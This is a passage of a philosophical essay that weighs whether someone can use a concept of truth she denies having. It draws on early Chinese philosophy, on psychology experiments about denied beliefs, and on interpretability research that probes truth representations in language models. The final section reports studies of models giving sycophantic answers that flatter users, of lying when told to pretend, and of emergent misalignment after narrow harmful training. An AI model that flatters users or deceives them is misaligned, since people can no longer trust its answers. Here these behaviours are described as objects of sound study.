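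Fraser and Asay and Saunders disagree about which words are the best evidence. Fraser relies partly on *dang* and thinks *ke* is mainly a logical term. Asay and Saunders include *ke*, because Mencius quotes two sayings of a rival and calls one *ke* and the other not. They think *dang* may name the property of truth, much as "correspondence" might in English, but they deny that anybody has shown it being used the way "true" is in everyday speech. The Mohists seem to use *dang* that way when they reject the claim that nobody wins a dispute, though they were writing as logicians. Both sides conclude that the writers had the concept of truth, so their disagreement affects only which expressions to translate as "true".

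### Hansen's later position

Hansen still holds his view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Translating and Interpreting Chinese Philosophy* (2015), revised in 2025, explains how he now applies it to "ox-horse is not horse", a statement that the Mohists called *ke*. "Ox-horse" is a compound for oxen and horses taken together. Hansen thinks both the statement in classical Chinese and its correct English translation are true. But he thinks the Mohists were not judging it to be true when they called it *ke*, only saying that the norms for using these words permit it.

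Hansen uses the concept of truth to describe what the Mohists said, and he doesn't think their language was untranslatable. He denies only that they had the concept. He can consistently say this, just as a biologist can describe a web with concepts the spider lacks. But the Mohists, unlike spiders, commented on other people's statements, and Hansen has to explain each comment as being about permissible usage.

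In *A New Look at the Classical Chinese Dào*, Hansen (2024) argues that Chinese thinkers treated language as a social practice with a history and valued competence over correct belief. On his account, they did not divide language, thought or the world into sentence-sized units, and they had no obvious counterpart of truth until Buddhism spread from India. The word *zhen*, which had meant "authentic" or "natural", then acquired a sense of "true" from the Buddhist contrast between reality and illusion.

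He may be right about the history of *zhen*, but his critics don't rely on that word. They point to *ran*, *dang*, *shi* ("right") and other expressions that were in use long before. Even if English speakers had borrowed "true" from another language in the Middle Ages, they could have said before then that something was so.

### Using a concept and theorising with it

Fraser separates two questions that Hansen's thesis conflates. The first is whether early Chinese philosophers treated truth as a *topic*, something to explain or to use in explaining other things. Fraser thinks it was marginal at most, since they were mainly looking for the right *dao*, or way, to live and to order the state. The second is whether they judged assertions to be true or false, and he thinks they did. Asay and Saunders agree with him on both points, and think Hansen turned a sound observation about what interested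 these philosophers into a claim about the minds of everyone who spoke the language.

That is a little hard on Hansen, who wrote about what people did when they philosophized. If having a concept means giving it a role in a theory, he could say that the conversation with Ci is irrelevant. For his critics, having the concept of truth means being able to think of a claim as true or mistaken, and Ci's question is very good evidence of that. To that extent, the two sides mean different things by "having the concept."

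They also disagree about substance, though. Even in Hansen's sense, the Later Mohists are a problem for his view, because they explained winning a dispute by saying that the winner's word fits the thing, which gives a notion very like truth a role in their theory. The texts therefore support the claim that Chinese philosophers *seldom* theorised about truth, which is closer to Munro's view than to Hansen's.

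Hansen's thesis also leaves out a possibility between adopting true claims and theorising about truth. A person can think that somebody's claim is mistaken, and say so, without a theory of what a mistake is. Xunzi, a later Confucian, uses *ran* to reject a claim about human nature in this way. He quotes Mencius as saying that people who study have a good nature, replies "This is not *ran*", and goes on to argue that Mencius has confused what people are born with and what they acquire by effort.

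It would be equally wrong to infer that ancient Chinese philosophers held an implicit theory of truth because they never stated one. Asay and Saunders think it worth investigating whether most of these philosophers were implicit deflationists. Brons objects that deflationism is itself a theory of truth, so someone who has never theorised about truth doesn't hold it.

Mozi didn't think that knowing a difference requires being able to explain it. In a passage that Hansen quotes, he says that a blind man can correctly say that bright things are white and dark things are black, but can't pick out the white objects from a mixture of black and white ones. Mozi concludes that the blind man doesn't know black from white. Applied to truth, this would count in favour of Ci, who asked whether he was mistaken, and of Mara, who can find the wrong entry in a ledger and say that it is wrong, but against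 a philosopher who could recite a definition of truth and do neither.

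## Experiments on people who use ideas they deny

Piet has to judge Mara, the bookkeeper, by one sentence and by what she does at work. Psychologists can ask a whole group of people what they deny, then give them a task in which they may use the denied idea anyway. In the best-known experiments, people denied a *belief*, such as that the dead still have thoughts, whereas Mara denies having a *concept*. How the results apply to her depends on exactly what the participants denied and whether they really contradicted that denial in the task.

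### The minds of the dead

In interviews for *Intuitive Conceptions of Dead Agents' Minds*, Bering (2002) asked people with different beliefs about the afterlife which biological and mental states a dead character would still have. Some were "extinctivists", who think that consciousness ends completely at death. Others were agnostic, or believed in reincarnation or in a consciousness that lasts forever. Whatever their beliefs, people were much more likely to say that mental states continued than that biological ones did, and the states they most often said continued were knowledge and emotions (University of Arkansas, *Reading the Minds of the Dead*). Even some extinctivists said that the dead character still had a mental state.

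Suppose somebody asks an extinctivist, who believes that minds end at death, whether a man killed in an accident knows that he is dead. The extinctivist answers, "Of course he does, he can see now that there's nothing afterwards." He has credited the man with knowledge, although on his own view the man no longer has a mind. But the extinctivist doesn't deny having the concept of a mind, and he needs it to state his view. In this he resembles the nihilist about truth, who understands what she denies. If he has made a mistake, it is about whether the dead have minds, or about whether he believes that they do.

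It isn't clear that the extinctivist believes his own answer. Bering argues that we think about the dead by imagining ourselves in their place, and that nobody can imagine having no thoughts. If he is right, the answer comes from a limit of the extinctivist's imagination, and the extinctivist might correct it as soon as he noticed.

Barrett and colleagues (2021) compare two more general explanations. According to intuitive dualism, people naturally think of minds and bodies as separate things that can exist without each other. A simpler account is that people think about bodies in one way, to predict what happens when somebody falls, and about agents in another way, to predict how somebody will feel. On this account, the extinctivist who was asked about a dead man's feelings may just have thought of him as an agent, without secretly believing that minds survive. When Barrett and colleagues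 put such questions to people in six populations, most of the answers were not dualist.

*Cognitive Foundations of Afterlife Beliefs* (2010) reports that later research found that belief in survival after death depends heavily on context. If someone attributes thoughts to a dead man after hearing about his funeral but not his autopsy, we can't infer that person's general view from a single interview.

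*Religious Intuitions and the Nature of "Belief"* (Alogna, Bering and colleagues, 2019) discusses nonbelievers who act "as if" they believe, such as atheists who are reluctant to sell their souls. An atheist may refuse because she half believes that she has a soul, but she may also find the request creepy or worry that her family would disapprove. Her refusal would be stronger evidence of belief if she turned down a large sum in private and then lay awake thinking about what might have happened to her if she had accepted.

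### Scientists with three seconds to answer

A teleological explanation explains something by its purpose. "Pens exist for writing" is a good one because somebody designed pens, but "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" is a bad one because trees don't produce oxygen for anybody's benefit. Physical scientists reject teleological explanations of natural phenomena. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tested whether scientists would accept more of these explanations when they had to answer quickly.

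The scientists judged statements as true or false, and some had only 3.2 seconds for each. Those with the time limit accepted 14 percentage points more of the bad teleological explanations than those with unlimited time, while their accuracy on control statements was only 3 points lower. Kelemen and colleagues concluded that people explain things by purposes by default, and that scientists suppress this habit but don't lose it. According to the British Psychological Society, time pressure had the same effect on humanities academics. They accepted fewer of these explanations than college students did, and no more than the physical scientists did. Rottman and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with adults in China and found differences of 14 points for teleological statements and 6 for controls.

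None of the scientists had denied having the concept of purpose. They use it to explain, for example, why a colleague bought a telescope, and only reject applying it to things that nobody designed. A scientist might also accept the sentence about trees because she reads it too fast and takes "so that animals can breathe" to describe a result of the oxygen rather than its purpose.

Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022), in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, suspected a more serious problem, that people in a hurry accept more false statements of every kind. Nobody secretly believes that people smoke in order to get lung cancer, so if time pressure makes people accept that statement too, it can't be a reliable way to uncover hidden beliefs.

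Roberts and colleagues tested 273 people online and 250 students. They followed the usual practice of excluding anyone who made too many mistakes on control statements or, in the hurried group, missed too many answers. After these exclusions, the results were as follows:

| | No time limit | 3.2 seconds | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, teleological statements | 62% correct | 45% correct | 0.79 |
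| Online, obviously false statements | 95% correct | 86% correct | 1.03 |
| Students, teleological statements | 61% correct | 40% correct | 0.96 |
| Students, obviously false statements | 95% correct | 85% correct | 1.48 |

The last column gives the difference between the two groups divided by how much individual scores typically vary. Time pressure had a larger effect on the teleological statements in percentage points, but a larger effect on the obviously false statements by this measure. This is because people vary widely in how many teleological statements they accept, while almost everybody rejects the obviously false ones.

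Neither way of comparing the statements is clearly the right one. When nearly everyone answers correctly, scores hardly vary, so even a small drop looks large by the second measure. Still, an advantage that disappears when measured differently is not enough to show that hurried answers reveal a hidden belief in purposes.

The exclusions also made the two groups less comparable. In the online study, Roberts and colleagues had to drop 62 of the 162 people in the hurried group but only 11 of the 111 in the other group. The people they dropped did worse on questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place (second, not first). People who do badly on these questions also tend to accept more teleological explanations, so dropping more of them from the hurried group probably made the effect of hurry look smaller than it was.

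Roberts and colleagues then looked at how long people took to answer without a time limit. If accepting a purpose is automatic and rejecting it takes effort, rejections should be slower. In the online study, people took an average of 4.46 seconds to reject a teleological statement and 4.35 seconds to accept one. Among the students, rejections were slightly faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. Roberts and colleagues suggest that an educated adult may think of both the purpose and the ordinary cause immediately. If so, we can't conclude that she really believes in the purpose and only says she believes in the cause.

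### Atheists and pictures of mountains

In *The divided mind of a disbeliever*, Järnefelt, Canfield and Kelemen (2015) showed non-religious adults 120 pictures, including 40 of natural things such as a giraffe, a maple tree and a mountain. For each picture, participants pressed "yes" or "no" to say whether any being had purposefully made the thing shown. Some could take as long as they liked, and others had at most 865 milliseconds.

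Järnefelt and colleagues ran the experiment with three groups: a general sample of North Americans, of whom 127 were non-religious, 148 members of atheist and similar organisations in North America, and 151 non-religious Finns. To check that hurried people weren't just pressing "yes", they asked other participants from the same groups whether a *human* had made each thing. The table gives the percentage of natural things for which non-religious people answered "yes":

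| Group | Made by some being: unhurried | Hurried | Made by a human: unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-religious North Americans | 22% | 38% | 7% | 9% |
| Members of atheist organisations | 3% | 16% | 1% | 4% |
| Non-religious Finns | 12% | 22% | 3% | 8% |

In each group, time pressure affected answers to the question about some being more than answers to the question about humans. The effect also appeared with nonliving things, so people can't have been thinking only of parents, such as a giraffe's.

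But with less than a second to answer, the atheists also made more mistakes about cartoon characters such as Spiderman, for which the right answer was "yes" because somebody had drawn them. Their wrong answers to these pictures rose from 3% to 17%, about as much as their "yes" answers to natural things. The mistakes about cartoons are hardly evidence that atheists secretly believe nobody drew Spiderman, so the "yes" answers to natural things may not reveal a hidden belief either. The question about humans is some evidence that those "yes" answers weren't mere confusion, because the participants who were asked it saw the same pictures under the same time limit, but it is also an easier question.

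Many of the participants hadn't fully denied the idea. Järnefelt and colleagues counted people as non-religious if they disagreed that a higher power, God or gods exist. They also asked about statements such as "Nature is a powerful being" and "Earth is alive". Only 138 of the non-religious participants rejected all of these statements, while 296 did not. A person who thinks that nature is a powerful being hardly contradicts herself by saying that some being made a mountain.

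The participants who rejected all these statements are therefore the best test. Among those who belonged to atheist organisations, hurry raised the "yes" answers from 1% to 5% for the question about some being, and by the same amount for the question about humans. Among the Finns, it raised them from 3% to 17% for some being and from 3% to 6% for humans. These subgroups were small, but their results suggest that the effect exists in some populations and is close to zero in others.

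Järnefelt and colleagues conclude too hastily that true non-belief may be rarer than previous research suggested. Members of atheist organisations had less than a second to answer, yet they still denied that anybody had made the natural things they were shown in 84% of cases. It seems odd to say that an atheist who gives the wrong answer one time in six, and would correct it a moment later, doesn't truly disbelieve in a maker.

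### Slips and working ideas

A woman who moved house last month might drive to her old address on her way home after a long day. She doesn't believe she still lives there. She groans and turns round when she sees the old front door, and she never planned to cook in the old kitchen. She has a habit that she can correct, and nothing else she does depends on it.

A hurried "yes" in one of these experiments may be similar. Suppose a physicist has three seconds to judge the sentence "The Earth has a moon in order to control the tides", and she accepts it. If she believed it, she should find it natural to ask what wanted the tides controlled, or why planets without seas have moons. She would probably withdraw her answer instead. If so, her answer shows how she responds to a sentence containing "in order to" under time pressure, but reveals little about how she thinks about the moon.

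Järnefelt and colleagues note that patients with Alzheimer's disease and adults with little scientific schooling openly accept many teleological explanations. This is better evidence than the slips for a lasting tendency to explain things by their purpose. People who have lost their knowledge of natural causes, or never had it, may rely on purposes instead, which suggests that the tendency is more than a verbal habit. But this evidence doesn't show that a physicist who knows the causes also believes in the purposes.

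In the experiments, people use the denied idea more often when they have no time to think. Mara's case is different, because nobody hurried her when she went back to the owner or gave Piet her verdict. She seems to rely on truth when she is working carefully and to deny having the concept when she is chatting over lunch. If one of the two is an unthinking habit, it may well be the denial, which she has been repeating for years.

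Piet could test this by giving her one second to say whether his heating estimate was right, given that it led the owner to buy a profitable saw. Suppose she says "wrong", thinks about it, and changes her answer to "right, because it worked". She would be like an atheist who briefly judges that someone made a mountain, and Piet would have some reason to think that her considered judgments follow her philosophy. Her quick "wrong" might be left over from growing up among people who talk that way. To find out whether it is more than a habit of speech, he could see whether it affects anything else, such as whether she now wants to check the tariff he used. But if she says "wrong" at once and still says it after thinking for ten minutes, he has learned nothing from the time limit that he couldn't have learned by waiting.

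### Societies in which people say that nobody can know another's mind

Anthropologists report that people in a number of Pacific societies say, or imply by their behavior, that nobody can know what is in another person's mind. Robbins and Rumsey (2008), in *Introduction: Cultural and Linguistic Anthropology and the Opacity of Other Minds*, suggest that members of these societies hold a doctrine that other minds are opaque. In many Melanesian societies, people don't discuss one another's intentions openly.

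These people's doctrine is evidence that they have a concept of other people's thoughts, though a visitor might conclude the opposite. A man who says that nobody can know what his neighbour is thinking has to understand that his neighbour is thinking something. Similarly, if Mara means only that nobody can be certain what is true, she has to have a concept of truth.

The doctrine that you can't know what someone else is thinking may be partly a rule of manners, and may not express a belief about what people can know. Robbins and Rumsey point out that the ability to work out what others are thinking may be part of human nature and play a part in communication everywhere, although some communities don't allow people to acknowledge it openly. A man may be fairly sure that his brother-in-law is avoiding him out of shame, but think it would be outrageous to say so. In *Knowing minds is a matter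 of authority*, Stasch (2008) emphasises the politics of what the Korowai of New Guinea say about whether other minds can be known. Telling others what somebody thinks can be a way of claiming authority over him, and a person may refuse to do it out of respect.

To test whether people don't know what others think or just consider it rude to say, a researcher could look at what they do when they don't have to talk about anybody's mind. Suppose a man's pig tramples his neighbour's garden, either because he left the gate open by mistake or because he opened it on purpose at night. If the villagers demand the same compensation in both cases, they may care only about the damage. But if they also start guarding their own gardens only when he did it on purpose, they are taking his intentions into account, even if nobody mentions them. A false-belief task could be informative for the same reason,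 if children can answer by pointing instead of saying what anybody thinks.

Even if the villagers blamed people equally for accidents and deliberate acts, they might still understand the difference. Many legal systems hold people liable for some accidental damage, although the judges know it was accidental. A community may decide that intentions shouldn't count because they are hard to prove, or because arguing about them causes feuds.

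Mara's sentence may also be partly a rule about how she talks. Perhaps she grew up with a preacher who called all his opinions "the truth", and she decided never to speak like that. "I have no concept of truth" would then be an exaggerated way of refusing to act like him, though after saying it for twenty years she might believe it literally. Piet could ask how she feels when *other* people call a claim true. If it embarrasses her, as swearing embarrasses some people, she probably objects to the word. Someone who lacked the concept would more likely be puzzled.

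### From a denied belief to a denied concept

The extinctivists, the scientists and the atheists all denied or rejected beliefs, and they needed the relevant concepts in order to do so. Someone who wants to use them as evidence about Mara has to argue roughly like this:

1. People can sincerely deny a belief that they nevertheless rely on.
2. Whether a person has a concept is no easier for her to find out than whether she has a belief.
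3. So a person can sincerely deny having a concept that she nevertheless relies on.

The experiments give some support to the first premise, though less than their titles suggest. The second premise seems right if having a concept is a competence, as Badici and Ludwig think. A person can often find out whether she believes something just by considering the question. If someone asks Mara whether the firm delivered twelve chairs, she thinks about the chairs and says yes. She can't find out this way whether she has the concept of truth, because she can think about chairs without learning which abilities she is using.

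Even so, the argument shows only that Mara could be wrong, not that she is.

Evidence for a concept also has to be broader than evidence for a belief. An atheist's reaction to a single picture could reveal a hidden belief in a maker, if we could rule out confusion, but no single reaction could show that she has a concept, because she has to be able to use it in many different thoughts. If Mara had once blurted out "That's not true!" when somebody accused her of theft, Piet couldn't conclude much. But she uses "wrong" all day about many different things, so a slip is a poor explanation of her behaviour.

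Mara may also have less reason than an atheist to watch what she says. A member of an atheist organisation knows which answers would embarrass her, and Järnefelt and colleagues designed their task to stop participants from using a simple trick to avoid answering "yes". Mara says "wrong" all afternoon without seeming to notice any conflict with what she said at lunch. Either she has never compared the two, or she doesn't think they conflict. Piet can find out which by pointing out the apparent conflict to her.

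### What people can report about their own thinking

Whether Piet may overrule Mara about her own mind depends on what she is an authority on. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People are sometimes unaware of something that influenced their response, or aware of it but not of its influence. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own behaviour by relying on a theory of what would normally cause it.

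In the best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. None of them gave the position as a reason. When the experimenters suggested it, nearly all denied that it had made any difference.

The shoppers knew which pair they preferred, even though they were wrong about why. Mara is likewise an authority on what she thinks. If she says she thinks Piet's estimate was too low, he has no business telling her that she doesn't. She has less authority on how she comes to think it, because she may not notice everything that leads her there. Her statement that she has no concept of truth is mostly about how she thinks, specifically the abilities she uses. Piet should accept that she believes it, but she may have got the belief from a theory, as the shoppers got their explanations.

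Critics have challenged Nisbett and Wilson almost from the beginning. Some objected that the pair never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. Others reanalysed an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows and found clear evidence that people had access to what was influencing their judgments. Some of the original evidence was also weak. Nisbett and Wilson based a conclusion about people who took a pill before receiving electric shocks on unpublished data, which they described in a few lines without statistics.

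*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more basic objection to how people have used the stockings example. The position of the stockings was a cause of the shoppers' decision, and being ignorant of a cause isn't the same as being ignorant of the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she felt the fabric of each pair, hesitated between the last two and settled on one, without knowing that the order of the stockings affected her. The essay adds that introspection differs from reasoning about a past decision, so a mistake in such reasoning doesn't show that introspection is unreliable.

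This is a good objection, and it restores some of Mara's authority. When she corrects an invoice, she can probably say accurately that she looked at the delivery note, saw "twelve" and changed the figure. Piet shouldn't reject that report because of an experiment about stockings. But she may describe every step correctly and still not recognise that one of them involved the concept of truth, just as a child can use verbs without having the concept of a verb. To classify the step, she needs a view about what the concept of truth is, and she has no special authority on that.

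The timing of a report matters too. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson and their opponents Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of the polarised opinions about introspection. Ericsson and Simon defended using verbal reports as data, particularly those people give by thinking aloud during a task. Other researchers who compared methods found that people forgot or invented a good deal when they described their thoughts afterwards, and recommended experiments to check whether reports of either kind are accurate.

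Piet could therefore ask Mara to think aloud while she goes through the ledger. She might say, "Fourteen, no, that can't be right, we only had twelve in the van." He would hear her judge a figure before she could fit the judgment into a philosophy. At lunch, she was summarising years of such judgments from memory, and she has probably never counted how often she asks whether something is right. "That can't be right" may be only a phrase she uses, so he should check what she says aloud as well, and the tests with harmless errors and lucky estimates would help.

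Piet still needs Mara to tell him what she was trying to deny, because he can't learn that from any ledger. If he shows her his results and she says, "All right, if that's what you mean by it, I use it all the time," he can be more confident that he has understood her than if he had only won the argument.

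## How language models represent truth

Piet can question Mara and watch her work, but he can't look inside her head while she decides that an invoice is wrong. Researchers can do something like that with a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. They can record every number the model computes as it processes a sentence, change some of them, and run the sentence again. This lets them investigate whether the model uses something like a concept of truth without relying on what it writes about itself.

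In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain how a language model predicts the next word. The model turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. Each layer also copies information from earlier words to later ones, so the list for the last word can reflect the whole sentence. The model uses the final version of that list to give every possible next word a probability. After "New Orleans is in", for example, "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one.

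The numbers in these lists are called activations. A real list contains thousands of activations, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a feature of a sentence, such as whether it is true, from the activations alone. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan whether somebody believes a claim.

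### Building a probe

To build one of the simplest probes, a researcher runs many true and false statements through the model and records the activations at the end of each. She then subtracts the average activations for the false statements from the average for the true ones. The result is a truth direction, which points from the average false statement to the average true one. To score a new statement, she multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in the truth direction and adds up the results.

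Suppose a model had only two activations per statement, with these values:

- "Paris is in France": (5, 4)
- "Toronto is in Canada": (3, 6)
- "Chicago is in Canada": (1, 2)
- "Hanoi is in Poland": (3, 0)

The average is (4, 5) for the true statements and (2, 1) for the false ones, so the truth direction is the difference between them, (2, 4). The point halfway between the averages is (3, 3), which scores 2 × 3 + 4 × 3 = 18. The probe therefore classifies anything above 18 as true. A new statement at (4, 3) scores 20 and counts as true, while one at (3, 2) scores 14 and counts as false.

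Suppose that "Paris is not in Australia" is at (4, 1) and "Paris is not in France" is at (2, 5). They score 12 and 24, so the probe gets both wrong. This happens because only the first activation tracks truth. The second tracks how closely the model associates the city with the country, and in the training sentences truth and association always went together. If the researcher adds negated sentences like these to her training data, the averages become (4, 3) for true statements and (2, 3) for false ones. The new direction, (2, 0), doesn't depend on the association, so the probe classifies both sentences about Paris correctly.

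In 2023 several groups reported that they could use probes to read truth from a language model's activations, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that some of these probes failed on sentences containing "not". *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) then used simple, uncontroversial statements and their negations, and found truth directions that worked across quite different topics, more clearly in larger models. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes another early objection, by Sebastian Farquhar and others, that methods that look for a truth direction without labelled examples may pick up whatever feature stands out most, such as the opinion of a person mentioned in the text.

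### Five kinds of truth

If a model has a concept of truth, we might expect it to represent the truth of a definition and the truth of a report about the weather in the same way. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this on Llama-3.3-70B, a model that the company Meta has released for anyone to download. They trained probes on five kinds of statement:

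- **definitional**, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- **empirical**, such as the boiling point of water;
- **logical**, such as what follows from two "if" statements;
- **fictional**, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor";
- **ethical**, such as "I told the jury the correct information".

Each probe's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and also transferred well to the other four kinds.

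The transfer to ethical statements is a little suspicious, though. Nobody can tell whether the speaker told the jury the correct information, and the label "true" here means only that doing so would be right. A direction that works for these sentences as well as for sentences about boiling points may partly track approval, which was also one of the simpler explanations for Mara's "that's right".

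Ying and colleagues also tested the probes on sycophantic answers. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after adding that the user favoured a particular answer and had, for example, a doctorate in mathematics. They counted a switch to the user's answer as sycophantic lying. In another test, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted *true* statements as lies because the user expected false ones. The probes scored only about 0.55 on both tests.

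The probes scored near 0.55 on the pretence test, which suggests that the instruction to pretend disturbed whatever they had been detecting. The labels in that test are reversed, so a probe for literal truth should have scored close to 0, and a probe for meeting the user's expectations close to 1. The failure therefore doesn't show that the probes had been detecting something other than truth.

Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the data together, and it did well on everything, including the sycophantic answers. They found several general directions like the probe's. After removing these and the directions shared by several kinds of statement, they still found others that worked for one kind of statement and performed near chance on the rest. They conclude that both general and narrow truth directions exist.

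But a general direction may come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose a model records the truth of definitions in its first activation and the truth of empirical claims in its second. A probe that adds the two activations will work for both kinds of claim, even if the model never adds them. The model would then resemble Otto, who memorised the meaning of every sentence separately, but the probe would make it look like Rosa, who understood the parts. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of narrow ones.

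The directions also change with training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Before this training, probes built from the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in both the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Afterwards, they scored 0.62 in the larger model and 0.59 in the smaller one. Ying and colleagues think this may help explain why the trained models flatter users more. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the experiment doesn't show that the change in the activations causes the flattery.

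### Layers, instructions and long sums

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that a truth direction also depends on the layer of the model. They trained a probe on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" at each of the 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false sentences of this type almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10 they got the negated sentences almost exactly backwards, as the probe did in the two-number example. Only the probes from the middle layers onwards classified negated sentences correctly. A researcher who tested only affirmative sentences at an early layer would have had excellent results from a probe that wasn't tracking truth.

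They then put the question "Is the following correct?" before each sentence. For simple facts, the truth direction with the question was nearly at right angles to the one without it, although differently worded questions gave similar directions. So the model seems to encode correctness differently when the task is to evaluate a sentence than when the sentence merely appears. Schouten and colleagues had also found that putting an unrelated sentence, or even random characters, in front of a claim often changed its score.

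Probes did worse on harder statements. On claims like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund," a probe trained on such claims scored 0.82, but one trained on similar claims about only two cities scored 0.57. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did poorly on sums with three, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13.

This limits the probes' uses, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks a general notion of truth. Mara can't tell whether a long sum is right until she has done it, and a model that hasn't worked out the sum has no result to represent as correct. To tell whether the model lacks the notion or just can't do the sums, we would need to know which sums it can do, and Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse its answers. They also tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

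### Likelihood, wording and the kind of author

A probe may classify statements correctly by detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as how likely the text is. A model trained to predict words has to represent likelihood, and true sentences are often more likely than false ones. In one of Llama 2's larger versions, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and likelihood for sentences about which country a city is in. For negated versions of these sentences, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", although it makes the sentence false. A probe that detected only likelihood would tend to get negated sentences wrong, so one that classifies both types correctly must be detecting something else as well.

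Wording is another possible explanation for the probes' success. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier that has access only to the words. After training on comparisons of numbers, the classifier scored 0.49 on Spanish translations, where 0.5 is chance, while the probes scored 0.97. This is strong evidence against this explanation. The evidence is weaker when the probes are trained only on "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y". A classifier that has learned to label sentences true when the bigger number comes first then gets every sentence wrong and scores 0.00. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, hardly better, and the one for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55.

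In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that a model represents what kind of author would write a sentence. Some authors in its training data are careful and others aren't, and their writing differs in recognisable ways. A model could then separate many truths from falsehoods by representing whether a sentence is typical of a truthful author. To test this, we would need to see what a model does when it writes as someone who is sincere and well informed for his time but wrong.

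### Playing Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B and a smaller model play 15 characters from the past. Ten were historical people, including Charles Darwin, and five were general types. For each character, they compared false claims the character would probably have accepted with false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

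Merely telling the larger model whom to play was enough for it to give the character's identity every time, but this hardly changed how it represented the character's false beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues then tried three kinds of further training. They set the average false statement at 0 and the average true one at 1, and measured how far training moved false claims towards 1. They also challenged the claims by replying "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and asked questions whose answers depended on them. The results for the larger model were:

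| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The deeper character training used a written description of the character's outlook and also trained the model on self-descriptions in the character's voice. Emergent misalignment is a known side effect of narrow training on harmful material, such as bad medical advice, in which the model also behaves badly on many other subjects. The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because its shift is for claims that deny or defend historical atrocities, while the others are for ordinary beliefs of a character's time.

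A model trained on examples of a character's answers can write fluently that the aether carries light while its activations stay much as they were before training. It can also withdraw the claim when challenged while staying in character. This counts against the strongest form of Joshi and colleagues' idea, that the truth score depends only on the kind of author the model is imitating.

Sturgeon and colleagues also looked for a direction that separated claims the character would accept from those the character would reject. This direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, so the probe wasn't just detecting whether the character would accept a claim.

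Plausibility is harder to rule out. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after the first kind of training, which had added only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the average false statement. Intelligent people once believed these claims, so they sound more sensible than "Hanoi is in Poland". The probe may partly measure how sensible a claim sounds, and Sturgeon and colleagues warn that it may track coherence or likelihood. A useful further test would pair plausible falsehoods with truths that sound absurd.

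### Changing the activations

Even a probe that detects only truth doesn't show that the model *uses* what the probe detects. Piet might learn to tell from the mud on Mara's boots whether she has been to the timber yard, but the mud doesn't affect how she keeps the books. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see what else changes.

Marks and Tegmark gave a model examples of statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" without a label. They then replaced some of the activations with those recorded for the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing those at the end of the sentence made the model more likely to answer TRUE. They also moved activations along the truth directions they had found, and the model then treated false statements as true and true ones as false. The survey *Training-Free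 Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) considers this more specific evidence that a model uses a representation than a probe's accuracy is.

The same method has given mixed results when the model has to answer questions rather than label statements. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that pushing activations along a learned correctness direction changed one model's accuracy by 9.1 percentage points on 617 questions. Pushing along a random direction made no significant difference, so the effect depended on the direction. But *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a correctness direction gave no comparable control, although another direction reliably affected whether the model refused to answer. Its explanation is that a model can always begin a refusal, but to answer correctly it needs the particular fact, which pushing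 in a general direction can't supply.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction, built by subtracting average activations, that separated questions about invented things from questions about real ones without error. Pushing the model's activations along this direction made it refuse *less* often and make up more answers. Reading a feature perfectly therefore doesn't guarantee that a researcher has found the part of the model that controls the behavior.

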